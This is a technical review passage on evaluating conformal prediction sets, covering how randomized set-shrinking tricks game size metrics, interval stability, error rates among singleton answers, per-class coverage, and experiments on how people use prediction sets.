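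Min and colleagues argue that badly specified models are common and that one realistic case is enough to show the risk. The logic is sound, but a model in which constant error makes up 98% of the interval length is not very realistic. Their test with conformalized quantile regression, which builds intervals from estimated upper and lower quantiles, is more persuasive. On MEPS-19 they used a bias of 1, which can explain at most 2 of the 4.60 units of average length, and the trick still reduced the average to 4.44. Average length fell on all ten data sets, although coverage also dropped on the concrete strength data, from 91% to 88%.

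### ImageNet and the ten criteria

For classification, Min and colleagues applied the trick to RAPS with nine networks on ImageNet. They again damaged the classifier first, by adding a large constant to the raw outputs of 300 of the 1,000 classes. Most sets then have to include about 300 wrong labels before they reach the right one. With the ResNeXt-101 network, the trick cut the average set size from 301.5 labels to 288.5. In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) got RAPS sets of about 2 labels with the undamaged network at the same target coverage.

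The researchers also computed the ten criteria of Vovk and colleagues. The trick gave better values on seven of them and worse values on S, F and OF. These are some of the results for ResNet-50, where lower is better:

| Criterion | RAPS | RAPS with the trick |
|---|---|---|
| N: number of labels in the set | 302.07 | 290.17 |
| M: share of sets with more than one label | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| OE: number of false labels in the set | 301.17 | 289.27 |
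| U: second-largest p-value | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| S: sum of all the p-values | 212.77 | 239.48 |

S is the average set size summed over every α, including very small ones. With p = 0.95, the trick cannot reach coverage above 95%. If it returns all 1,000 labels whenever α is below 0.05 and the coin flip results in an answer, S should be 0.95 × (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 212.77) ≈ 239.5, which matches the published figure. F and OF rise for the same reason. This protection against the trick is partly accidental, since it comes from error rates the user did not ask for.

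The improvement on OE is more surprising. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) uses OE in place of a proper scoring rule because its authors know of none for prediction sets in classification. The theorem behind OE concerns the true probabilities, so when a classifier's probabilities are badly wrong, a lower OE does not necessarily mean more useful sets.

### Singletons and empty sets as a check

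M fell from 1.00 to 0.95 because it counts an empty set as a success. The singleton rate would have shown no improvement, because almost none of the sets were singletons with or without the trick.

At small α, the trick should usually lower the singleton rate, which counts against it. Suppose a method returns 60% singletons at 90% coverage and 50% at 94.7%. With the trick, the rate is 0.95 × 50% = 47.5%. The stricter level turns some singletons into larger sets, and the coin flip then replaces 5% of the remaining singletons with empty sets.

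The trick would be easier to see directly in the share of empty sets, which rises from almost zero to 5%. *Conformal Prediction in Multi-User Settings* (2023) lists this share as a separate measure alongside N and M. One could also count each empty set as all 1,000 labels, because the user still has every label to consider. The average set size for ResNet-50 would then be about 340 with the trick, compared with 302 without it.

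With a small change, the trick passes the check for empty sets. Min and colleagues replaced the zero-length intervals with very short ones, and the average length still fell on all ten regression data sets. In classification, using the coin to select inputs that receive only the top label could raise the singleton rate, as happened with signed predictability on the equally blurred photographs. A plot of all the set sizes would expose the trick more reliably than any single share or average, because a cluster of tiny sets would stand out.

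### Interval stability

The remedy that Min and colleagues propose is to measure the randomness itself. Keep the calibration set fixed, run the method many times on the same input, and compute the variance of the set size. The average of this variance over all inputs is the interval stability:

IS = E[ Var( |C(X)| given X and the calibration set ) ].

Despite its name, a high interval stability means that the method is unstable. If the original intervals all have length L at the stricter level, the trick has an interval stability of p(1 − p) × L². Bob's is 0.75 × 0.25 × 5² ≈ 4.7, and Alice's is zero. An earlier overview of the field, *Set-valued classification* (2021), lists as a possible disadvantage of conformal prediction that the same input can get different sets in different experiments.

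In the ImageNet tests, interval stability was between 0.01 and 0.20 for RAPS, which is itself slightly random, and about 12 with the trick. For ResNet-50 with the trick, the formula gives about 4,400, but the paper reports 11.86 without explaining the difference. The published values can distinguish the two methods, but they shouldn't be read as variances in set size.

Every deterministic method has an interval stability of zero by design, as Min and colleagues acknowledge, and they describe a zero as a pass on this one test. It is easy to construct a method that passes and is just as bad as the coin method. Suppose Bob decides by the last digits of the patient's file number instead of a coin. Each patient now gets the same answer every time, so the interval stability is zero, but a quarter of them are still told "0 years". If file numbers are unrelated to recovery, average length and coverage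 don't change either.

Something similar could happen by accident in localized conformal prediction, which widens or narrows each interval according to an estimate of how noisy the data are near that input. Min and colleagues show that the trick is an extreme case of this method, where the noise estimate is random and sometimes almost zero. Once trained, such an estimator may give the same answer every time, so its randomness is visible only if the test retrains it for each run. Min and colleagues warn that a researcher who retrains the estimator several times and reports the best run could get shorter intervals without learning anything about the data.

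Interval stability also depends only on set size. A method that returned a random pair of labels each time would have an interval stability of zero, even though the labels would keep changing.

*Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) proposes "set stability", the variance of the average set size across calibration sets. This measure would largely fail to detect the trick, because averaging over many inputs cancels out the effect of the coin tosses.

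### Empty sets and randomness in real methods

Min and colleagues do not identify any published method whose advantage came from this kind of randomness. They say it could occur in localized methods and in random tie-breaking.

RAPS is a useful test case because it uses random numbers openly. Angelopoulos and colleagues, who designed it, show that its randomness can add or remove at most one label per set. The randomness helps keep coverage close to the target. An audit of software packages in *pyconformal* (2026) found that MAPIE's default APS and RAPS, which leave out the randomness, gave sets about 20% larger than the randomized versions but also had coverage of about 97% at a target of 90%. The randomized versions gave smaller sets at least partly because randomization removed unneeded coverage, whereas the trick keeps coverage the same and makes most of the sets larger.

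Some real methods often return empty sets, even without a coin flip. In *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) found that the rule with the smallest average set size can leave a whole region of inputs with no label. In their example with three overlapping classes, this region is visible at an error rate of 20% per class, smaller at 10%, and gone at 5%. In *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021), a method tested on breast cancer data returned an empty set almost 19% of the time and never returned both labels. Its average set size was therefore about 0.81, below the one label that a definite answer needs.

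These empty sets lower the average size as the trick's do, but they depend on the input and can carry information. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) gives an example in which the error rate is 20% and 20% of the sets are empty. The empty sets then account for nearly all the errors, so most of the remaining predictions should be correct. The trick also leaves the remaining sets a little more reliable than the target, but the inputs that get empty sets are no more unusual than any others.

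Boman evaluates scores only at error rates below the classifier's own. This is a reasonable safeguard against empty sets from ordinary scores, but it does not work against the trick, which left 5% of the sets on ImageNet empty even though the damaged classifiers were wrong far more than 10% of the time.

Sadinle and colleagues offer two ways to remove empty sets. The simpler one fills each empty set with the classifier's top label. This cannot lower coverage, and it raises the average set size by exactly the share of sets that were empty. The second method lowers the thresholds step by step, adding as few labels as possible, until every input has at least one. They prefer the second method when finding ambiguous inputs matters, because some inputs with empty sets turn out to have two plausible labels. They also take a large empty region as a sign that the classes are easy to separate and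 that the user could reasonably set a stricter error rate.

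## Error rates within groups and among single-label answers

An empty prediction set is always wrong, and a set that contains every label is always right but uninformative. Users who ignore the sets containing every label are left with all of the errors among fewer predictions, so at 95% coverage, the answers they act on can be wrong much more than 5% of the time.

### Singletons when there are two labels

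Suppose a medical classifier has only the labels "healthy" and "sick". Its prediction sets can be empty, hold one label or hold both. Empty sets always miss the true label and sets with both labels never do, so the overall error rate is

α = share of empty sets + singleton rate × error rate among singletons.

Solving for the last term gives

error rate among singletons = (α − share of empty sets) / singleton rate.

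If α is 0.05 and no sets are empty, the error rate among single-label answers is 0.05/0.5 = 10% when half the sets are singletons, and 0.05/0.2 = 25% when only a fifth are.

With more than two labels, a set can hold several labels and still miss the true one. Some errors may fall on such sets, so the formula gives only an upper limit on the error rate among single-label sets. The error rate equals this limit when every larger set contains all the labels, as with SOCOP at λ = 0. On Wang and colleagues' exam questions, with a target error rate of 5%, this method gave a single answer to 45.6% of questions, so about 11% of its single answers were wrong. The smallest-set method gave a single answer to 32.5%, so at most about 15% of its single answers were wrong.

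Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, use the two-label formula to turn conformal prediction into a classifier that answers only when the set is a singleton. They take a set with both labels to mean that the input is ambiguous, and an empty set to mean that it is unlike the earlier examples. They also found that previous papers had used several formulas for the error rate of singletons, none quite right for its setting.

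The user can estimate the error rate among single-label answers without true labels. If n inputs produce e empty sets and s single-label sets, the estimate is (nα − e)/s. With 1,000 inputs, α = 0.05, 10 empty sets and 600 single-label sets, the estimate is 40/600, or 6.7%. Repeating the calculation for many values of α gives a curve of the error rate against the share of inputs left unanswered.

Such a curve also shows which singleton rates no α can achieve. Raising α first turns two-label sets into singletons and later turns singletons into empty sets, so the singleton rate rises and then falls. In a test on the biodegradability of chemicals, a nearest-neighbour method gave single-label answers for at most about 40% of inputs, whatever α the user chose.

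The formula is exact only if errors occur at a rate of exactly α. That requires random tie-breaking and a method that learns the true label after every prediction. With a fixed calibration set, the long-run error rate can be somewhat above α, so Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues run the method at a stricter rate. With 500 calibration examples, a user who wants to be 90% sure that the overall error rate is at most 10% has to run it at about 5.2%. If half of the resulting sets are singletons and none are empty, the error rate among singletons is at most 20%, with the same certainty. (The published formula has the stricter rate in the numerator, which would give 10.4%, but the argument supports only the original rate.)

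### Controlling the error rate of informative sets

A more direct approach calibrates only the answers that the user will act on. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (Gazin, Heller and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the user decides in advance which sets count as informative, such as singletons, sets of at most two labels, or sets that exclude "healthy". The method returns only informative sets and limits their false coverage rate, which is the expected share of returned sets that miss the true label.

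Their basic procedure, InfoSP, can be carried out in rounds:

1. Build a set for every input at the target error rate α, and keep the informative ones.
2. Multiply α by the share of all inputs that remain, and rebuild the remaining sets at this stricter rate.
3. Drop any set that is no longer informative, and repeat step 2 until none drop out.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and α is 0.1. If 600 sets are informative, the method rebuilds them at an error rate of 0.06, which leaves 500 informative. It rebuilds those at 0.05, which leaves 480, and at 0.048 all 480 stay informative. At that rate, the expected number of misses among all 1,000 inputs is at most 48. Even if every miss fell on the 480 returned sets, 10% of them would be wrong. The full proof is harder because the same data determine both which sets the method returns and how large they are.

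This limit is too cautious if some misses fall on inputs without a returned set. That cannot happen when every incomplete set counts as informative, since a set that misses the true label is always incomplete. With two labels, the error rate among the returned singletons is then almost exactly α. Such misses can occur when the user wants to exclude a particular class. For these cases, Gazin and colleagues offer a second procedure, InfoSCOP, which first uses part of the calibration data to discard inputs unlikely to get an informative set.

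One experiment tested InfoSP and InfoSCOP on small photographs of birds, cats and dogs, with α = 0.1 and 100 runs. Returning every informative set from ordinary conformal prediction gave an error rate of roughly 15%, above the 10% target. InfoSP and InfoSCOP kept the rate at or below 10%. They returned fewer sets, but the average set size was about the same.

Selection does not always raise the error rate. In one regression simulation of InfoSCOP, the user wanted only intervals that excluded a range of ordinary values, and the forecasts were most accurate outside that range. The uncorrected intervals were therefore wrong less often than the target error rate allowed, and InfoSCOP could make them narrower.

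Solomon, Roquain and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach*, choose the set and decide whether to return it in a single step. A correct set of s labels earns 1/s. If P is the estimated probability that a set contains the true label, the set's value is

P/s + μ × (P − (1 − α)),

where μ is a weight on errors that the calibration data determine. The method picks the informative set with the highest value, and returns nothing if that value is not above zero.

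With α = 0.1 and sets of at most two labels, an input whose labels have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gets the top label if μ is below 1/3, the top two if μ is between 1/3 and 4, and no answer if μ is higher. An input with probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 always gets an answer, because its top two labels have a combined probability of 0.95. Mortier and colleagues objected to valuing sets at 1/s because a random guess can then score as well as a certain answer. The objection has less force here, since wrong guesses count against the error limit.

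When only single-label sets count as informative, the method returns the top label if its probability is above a threshold and otherwise gives no answer. The threshold is the lowest one at which the estimated error rate among answers is at most α. Suppose that, at some threshold, 39 of 999 calibration examples would get a wrong answer and 800 of 1,000 new inputs would get an answer. The estimated error rate is (39 + 1)/1,000 divided by 800/1,000, or 5%. The method works with any number of labels, and it limits the error rate for users who act only on single-label answers.

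In tests on ten classes of photographs, the method of Solomon and colleagues achieved a much higher total value than InfoSP and InfoSCOP while keeping the error rate within the target. But its guarantee applies to a batch of inputs, and a weed sprayer has to act on each image as it arrives. The version that handles inputs one at a time has a much weaker guarantee. It limits only the probability that an input gets an answer and the answer is wrong, which ordinary prediction sets already limit. In the simulations, the two versions still had almost the same error rates.

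### Errors by class in a spam filter

Error rates can also differ between kinds of input when nearly every set is a singleton. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, tested a spam filter on a public collection of 4,601 messages. He used 2,602 for training, 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing, set α to 5%, and repeated the experiment eight times with different random divisions. The average error rates were:

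| Messages | One threshold | Separate threshold for each class |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.75% | 5.11% |
| Genuine email | 3.64% | 5.10% |
| Spam | 9.06% | 5.15% |
| Few dollar signs | 6.70% | |
| Many dollar signs | 2.86% | |

With one threshold for both classes, the filter missed the true label two and a half times as often for spam as for genuine email. Messages with few dollar signs look more like ordinary email, but the filter made more errors on them than on messages with many. This is probably because messages with many dollar signs are nearly all spam and therefore easy to classify.

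Using a separate threshold for each class removes the difference between the classes. To decide whether "spam" belongs in a set, the method compares the message only with the spam in the calibration set, and it does the same for "email". The coverage guarantee then holds for each class.

However, a user sees the filter's answer, not the true class, and equal error rates for the two classes do not make the two answers equally reliable. Vovk's averages imply that about 39% of the messages were spam. With one threshold, about 5% of single "spam" answers and 5% of single "email" answers were wrong. With separate thresholds, about 7% and 3% were wrong. This is worse if, as Vovk says, losing genuine email does more harm than letting some spam through. He suggests treating a message as spam only when the p-value of "email" is at or below α, so that the filter discards at most a share α of genuine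 email.

His results also show that the estimate of the singleton error rate can be too low. In the second run, 2.7% of the sets were empty, the rest were singletons, and 6.9% of all sets missed the true label. The estimate from α is (0.05 − 0.027)/0.973 = 2.4%, but 4.3% of the singletons were wrong. A threshold that happens to be too low produces more errors and more empty sets, and the extra empty sets lower the estimate even though the overall error rate is above the target.

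Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues apply the same estimate separately to groups that the user can recognise in advance, such as men and women or people of different ages. That is impossible for true classes, because nobody knows how many of the empty sets belong to each class until the true labels are available.

### Coverage by set size

Prediction sets can also be grouped by their own size. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced a measure of this kind, size-stratified coverage violation (SSCV), in their work on RAPS. It is the largest gap, in either direction, between the target coverage and the actual coverage of any size group. Wang and colleagues computed it on ImageNet for sets of 0–1, 2–3, 4–10, 11–100 and 101–1,000 labels, with a target coverage of 95%. For SOCOP and RAPS, they used separate images to choose the settings that made the violation smallest. The results for ResNet152-v2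 were:

| Method | Average set size | Non-singletons | SSCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest-set | 2.28 | 46.7% | 0.197 |
| SOCOP | 3.37 | 30.4% | 0.039 |
| RAPS | 8.57 | 44.8% | 0.031 |
| Pure singleton | 250.5 | 25.0% | 0.050 |

Coverage cannot exceed a 95% target by more than 0.05, so a violation of 0.197 must come from a group with too little coverage. In the worst size group of the smallest-set method, the sets contained the true label only about 75% of the time. The method keeps its sets small partly by covering some groups less than others, as it did with the sharp and blurred photographs. SOCOP reduced the violation to 0.039 but added 1.1 labels per set. Part of this advantage comes from tuning SOCOP, since the smallest-set method has no setting to adjust.

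SSCV counts coverage above the target as a violation, as well as coverage below it. The pure singleton method has a violation of exactly 0.050 because its complete sets always contain the true label, which is harmless. Its singletons are wrong about 6.7% of the time, only 1.7 percentage points more than the target. SOCOP's violation is lower, at 0.039, but could reflect a larger shortfall, since a group with 91.1% coverage would produce it. A table of coverage for each size group would show whether it does.

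A method can also do well on SSCV by returning sets of one size. Method A from the earlier comparison always returned two labels and had 90% coverage, so its violation is zero however much its coverage varies between kinds of input. But SSCV would easily detect the Prejudicial Trick in the ImageNet tests by Min and colleagues, where nearly all the sets with at most one label were empty. Coverage in that group would be close to zero.

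### The price of covering every input equally

As groups become finer, guaranteeing coverage within each one gets closer to guaranteeing it at every input, which no informative method can do for all distributions when inputs vary continuously. Vovk's version of this result, which builds on a lemma by Lei and Wasserman, also gives a lower bound on average set size. A method with this guarantee would have to include each label with probability at least 1 − α, so its sets would contain at least (1 − α) × K of the K labels on average.

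With 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the prediction sets would need to contain at least 900 labels on average. A spam filter's sets would need to average at least 1.8 labels out of two. In regression, the intervals would be infinitely long with probability at least 1 − α. Users who accept assumptions about the distribution can get useful sets. For example, Vovk mentions a method that achieves this with coverage at every input if the data follow a linear model with normally distributed errors.

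Barber and colleagues studied a weaker goal, coverage of 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. An ordinary method can achieve this if it is run at the stricter error rate α × δ. For example, 99% coverage overall guarantees 90% coverage in every group of at least 10% of inputs, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, they would affect at most a tenth of its members. Barber and colleagues proved that no distribution-free method can do much better when the groups can be chosen freely and the inputs vary continuously. For a few groups fixed in advance, the prediction sets need far less enlargement because each group can have its own threshold.

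### Many classes with few examples

Separate thresholds work less well when there are hundreds of classes. At α = 0.1, a class with fewer than nine calibration examples gets an infinite threshold, so its label appears in every set. Vovk advises that a typical group have at least about 100 examples.

Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2026), in *Cluster Frequency Conformal Prediction for Local Coverage*, tried to even out coverage without separate thresholds. They cluster inputs by a network's internal features and use part of the calibration data to find how common each label is in each cluster. They then mix these frequencies with the network's own probabilities and apply an ordinary score with one threshold. Their main measure is the share of classes whose coverage on the test data reaches the target. With the hinge score and a target of 90%, the averages over five random divisions of the data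 were:

| Data | Method | Classes reaching 90% | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | One threshold | 51.6% | 8.0 |
| | Separate thresholds | 56.8% | 11.2 |
| | Clusters | 59.2% | 7.9 |
| ImageNet | One threshold | 49.9% | 1.8 |
| | Separate thresholds | 49.3% | 3.9 |
| | Clusters | 50.8% | 1.9 |

On ImageNet, separate thresholds more than doubled the average set size, but no more classes reached the target. Clustering gave the best result on this measure in 15 of 16 comparisons across four data sets and four scores, though often by a small margin.

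Only about half of the classes reach the target, but chance alone produces figures like this. If a method had a true coverage of exactly 90% in every class, only about 58% of the classes would show coverage of 90% or more in a test with 100 images per class. The share of classes that reach the target also doesn't reflect how far the others fall short, and it rises when a method covers more overall.

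Lavi and colleagues therefore report two further measures, on which their method was not always the best. The first is how far the worst class's coverage falls below the target, and the second is the average shortfall, weighted by how common each class is, with classes above the target counted as zero. They note that their method can leave a few unusual classes with poor coverage, because the clusters blend them with their neighbours.

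Small classes distort these measures too. ImageNet-V2 has 1,000 classes with only ten photographs each. Even if true coverage were exactly 90% in every class, at least one class would have about an 80% chance of five or more misses out of ten, a shortfall of at least 40 percentage points. The average shortfall would be about 3.5 points. With the APS score, Lavi and colleagues report an average shortfall of 4.1 points for their method, after raising its overall coverage by one point, and 4.3 for the best alternative. Chance could account for most of both figures. The methods differ more clearly in average set size, which was 35.8 labels for theirs and 64.7 for the alternative.

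## Experiments with people who use prediction sets

Coverage, average set size and the singleton rate don't measure what people do with prediction sets. In four experiments with about 4,500 participants in total, researchers tested whether people choose the right label more often when they can see a prediction set. When coverage was similar, people usually did better with smaller sets. Coverage mattered mainly when one method's sets included the right label far more often than another's. None of the experiments separated the effect of a smaller average size from the effect of more singletons.

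### Sets of varying size against sets of three

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 450 people and three tasks. Participants named an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, picked the emotion in a Reddit comment, or decided what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the classifier's top three labels, and 50 saw a RAPS set. The researchers set α so that the RAPS sets would have about the same coverage as the top three labels. They told participants the coverage and let them choose labels outside the set.

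| Task | Average RAPS set | Coverage, top three | Coverage, RAPS | Effect of RAPS against top three | Effect of RAPS against no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (20 labels) | 1.68 | 95.0% | 94.1% | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Emotions (10 labels) | 2.49 | 94.4% | 91.8% | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Names (20 labels) | 1.82 | 98.3% | 98.2% | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Each effect is a difference in mean accuracy divided by the standard deviation between participants. All six were statistically significant. On emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with RAPS and 55.4% with the top three, with standard errors of 1.2 and 1.3 points. This difference of 3.7 percentage points corresponds to the effect of 0.4.

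Higher coverage cannot explain the advantage of RAPS, because the top three labels had slightly higher coverage in every task. Limited coverage also doesn't explain most of the participants' errors on emotions. The RAPS sets missed the right label about 8% of the time, but participants were wrong 41% of the time, so in at least a third of the trials they chose a wrong label even though the set contained the right one.

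The effect on speed was less consistent. RAPS made people clearly faster on names but made no reliable difference on the other two tasks.

People with RAPS sets chose a label from the set 95%, 92% and 99% of the time in the three tasks, close to the stated coverage of 94%, 92% and 98%. When participants were given the top three labels instead, they chose one of them 97%, 94% and 99% of the time. Cresswell and colleagues suggest that sets of varying size may better show people when to trust them. The evidence for this is weak, because the top three labels contained the right answer slightly more often than participants had been told.

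On the emotion and name tasks, the classifier's top label alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help. It was right 67.2% of the time on emotions.

### A thousand labels and corrupted photographs

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, gave people a much longer list of labels to choose from. Each of the 600 participants labelled 16 ImageNet photographs, using a search tool to find labels among the 1,000 available. A quarter of the participants saw no predictions. The others saw the classifier's top label, its top ten labels, or a RAPS set with a target coverage of 95%. Of these three, only the RAPS sets were shown without the classifier's estimated probabilities.

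Twelve of the 16 photographs had heavy blur, snow or frost added. The researchers had calibrated RAPS on clean photographs, so the coverage guarantee did not apply to the altered ones. They also divided the photographs by whether they were easy or hard for the classifier, and by whether their RAPS sets were smaller or larger. In the table, the figure in brackets is how often the display contained the right label.

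| Photographs | Average RAPS set | No help | Top label | Top ten | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, hard, smaller sets | 8.0 | | 55.6% (40%) | 64.5% (100%) | 74.2% (90%) |
| Corrupted, easy | 16.6 | | 89.6% (100%) | 85.7% (100%) | 79.5% (100%) |
| Corrupted, hard, smaller sets | 30.1 | 23.6% | 16.9% (0%) | 36.3% (60%) | 45.1% (90%) |
| Corrupted, hard, larger sets | 90.8 | 52.2% | 40.9% (10%) | 30.1% (20%) | 51.1% (90%) |

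(Zhang and colleagues show the two missing results only in a graph.) The 95% intervals extend between three and eight points on either side.

On the easy corrupted photographs, every display contained the right label, and people did best with the single label and worst with RAPS. The length of the list only partly explains this, because half of these photographs had RAPS sets of about five labels, and people still seemed to do worse with those sets than with the top ten. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the probabilities shown with the top ten may have helped.

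Coverage made a large difference on the hard corrupted photographs, where RAPS produced larger sets that still contained the right label 90% of the time. But these sets were not always useful. People who had to look through 91 labels were no more accurate than people who had no help.

These results depend on only ten photographs per group, or 20 for the easy corrupted ones. The statistical model allows for differences between participants but not between photographs, so the intervals understate how much the results could change with other photographs. People without help did much better on the hard photographs whose prediction sets were larger than on those whose sets were smaller, which suggests that the choice of photographs mattered a lot.

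Over all 16 photographs, accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top ten and 66% with RAPS. Any display was much better than none, and the differences between displays were small. Participants with RAPS or the top ten took slightly longer. On average, participants said they would pay $1.70 to use the top label again, $1.84 for the top ten and $1.78 for RAPS.

### Requiring people to choose from the set

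Participants in both of these experiments could ignore the set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared this freedom with a strict rule under which people had to pick a label from the set. In the experiment, 2,751 people made 194,407 choices about 1,200 distorted photographs in 16 categories. People without help were right 76.0% of the time, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. The researchers used the hinge score with a fixed calibration set, and for each photograph they tested every set that any α could produce.

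The strict rule gave higher accuracy at every competitive value of α. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain that people free to leave the set seldom found the right label when the set missed it, and more often chose a wrong label when the set contained the right one. The second group includes people who chose a wrong label from within the set, which the strict rule also allows, so it is not an exact count of the errors that the rule prevents. The difference in accuracy was measured directly and doesn't depend on this explanation.

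Under the strict rule, coverage is an upper limit on people's accuracy if no sets are empty, and every singleton becomes an automatic decision. Lowering α raises the limit but enlarges the sets.

In the same experiment, when a set contained the right label, people chose that label more often if the set was smaller, except on the easiest photographs. The researchers compared different set sizes within groups of similarly difficult photographs, so this is better evidence for an effect of size than a comparison between easy and hard inputs.

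Restricting people to the options in a prediction set can also harm someone who would have been right without the restriction. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, developed a method that keeps the frequency of this harm below a limit the user chooses. Using data from two studies with people, they found a trade-off between avoiding this harm and average accuracy.

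### The set that makes a person most accurate

A smaller prediction set is not always better for a person who has to choose a label from it. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* with an example that has three numbered labels. The version below uses animals instead of numbers.

A blurred photograph shows a dog with probability 0.40, a fox with 0.35 and a wolf with 0.25. An expert never confuses foxes with wolves but calls either of them a dog 40% of the time. When the animal is a dog, the expert guesses at random among the three. If the prediction set leaves out a label, the expert keeps the same proportions among the remaining labels.

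| Set | Probability that it contains the right label | Expert's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 40% | 40% |
| dog, fox | 75% | 41% |
| dog, fox, wolf | 100% | 49% |
| fox, wolf | 60% | 60% |

With the set "fox, wolf", the expert is always right when the animal is one of those two, so the expert's accuracy is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. This is higher than with the best singleton, which is a smaller set, or with the full set, which has higher coverage. A conformal method that ranks labels by probability can never return "fox, wolf", because it always adds "dog" first. Of the three sets that such a method can return, the largest gives the highest accuracy.

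Finding the best set requires knowing which labels the person confuses. Even with that knowledge, the problem is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always solves it. De Toni and colleagues therefore use a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the label that most raises the person's estimated accuracy and keeps the best set it finds.

In one task with ten labels, a simulated person was right 54.0% of the time alone, 73.7% with hinge sets and 78.4% with greedy sets. The greedy sets were larger on average, but they included both the right label and the label most often mistaken for it only a third to a half as often as hinge sets did. In a harder task, hinge sets contained the right label 63.7% of the time and greedy sets only 50.2%, yet accuracy was 34.0% with hinge sets and 36.4% with greedy sets.

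The gain was smaller when the researchers modelled the simulated person on real people's mistakes. On the most distorted photographs, accuracy was 86.0% with hinge and 87.4% with the algorithm, and on the least distorted ones it was 95.7% with both. The algorithm was also given an exact model of how the simulated person would choose. De Toni and colleagues compared the simulation with real choices from the experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, and found that the simulation followed the same trend but tended to overestimate accuracy.

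### Unequal benefit between groups

Prediction sets can help people more with some kinds of input than with others. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, with 600 participants and three tasks: guessing a person's occupation from a photograph, guessing it from a short biography, and guessing the emotion in a recorded voice. They grouped the inputs by the age or gender of the person in the photograph, biography or recording, not by the participant's.

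A quarter of the participants had no help. The rest saw one of three kinds of set, all with a target coverage of 90%. Two kinds were conformal, one with a single threshold for everyone and the other with a separate threshold for each group. The third kind kept every label whose estimated probability was above a cut-off, as the hinge score does, but the researchers chose the cut-off to give a certain average set size.

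Cresswell and colleagues measured the benefit for each group as the odds of a right answer with prediction sets divided by the odds without them. The last column of the table shows the ratio of the largest group benefit to the smallest, so 1 means equal benefit.

| Task | Kind of set | Largest gap in coverage (points) | Largest gap in average set size (labels) | Ratio of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
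| Photographs | Size cut-off | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| | One threshold | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| | Separate thresholds | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Biographies | Size cut-off | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| | One threshold | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| | Separate thresholds | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Voices | Size cut-off | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |
| | One threshold | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| | Separate thresholds | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |

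In all three tasks, using a separate threshold for each group made coverage more equal across groups than using one threshold for everyone, but it made the benefit of the sets less equal. Raising coverage for a group that is hard to classify means adding labels to its sets, while the sets for easy groups shrink. With one threshold, the sets raised the odds of a right answer by 34% for women's voices and 36% for men's. With separate thresholds, they raised the odds by 43% for women's voices and 12% for men's.

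Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for equal set sizes or equal singleton rates instead, since gaps in each were strongly correlated with gaps in the accuracy gained. The biography task in the table is a clear exception, because the size cut-off gave men and women almost identical average set sizes but the benefit was as unequal as with separate thresholds. The ratios are also uncertain. They would tend to be above 1 by chance even if the true benefits were equal, and many of the results for single groups in the photograph task were not statistically significant.

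None of the three kinds of set was designed to equalise set sizes between groups, so this proposed remedy still needs a direct test. It would also make the sets for hard groups miss the right label more often. The participants could choose a label outside the set, but if they had to choose from it, each miss would guarantee an error and equal coverage would matter more.

### Smaller averages or more singletons

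When coverage was similar, both set size and the singleton rate predicted usefulness better than coverage did. Which of the two matters more is less clear. In their first study, Cresswell and colleagues tested a second version of RAPS on the emotion task with 50 more people. The average set size rose from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. People were about equally accurate with sets of a given size in both versions, so accuracy fell because there were fewer small sets, especially singletons. But the 2.2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and set size and the singleton rate changed together, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

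There is some evidence that prediction sets help people most when they contain a single label. RAPS improved accuracy most on inputs where it returned a singleton, compared with people who had no help on the same inputs. However, in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, showing people the top label, which is always a singleton, made them less accurate when it was wrong.

A decisive experiment would compare two methods like A and B from the earlier example. A always returns two labels, while B returns six singletons and four sets of four. Suppose people accept every singleton, always choose from the set, and find the right label in 80% of the pairs and 60% of the sets of four that contain it. They would be right 72% of the time with A. With B, they would be right 78% of the time if the one set that misses the right label is a set of four, and 74% if it is a singleton. If people instead found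 the right label in 90% of the pairs that contain it, their accuracy with A would be 81%, higher than with B in either case. The better method therefore depends on how quickly people's accuracy falls as sets grow, which a builder could measure in a small pilot study.

None of the experiments with people compared hinge with margin, PIP or SOCOP. De Toni and colleagues compared hinge with APS, RAPS and a related score in their simulations, using the best α for each. The choice of score changed accuracy by at most about three points, and no score was always best.

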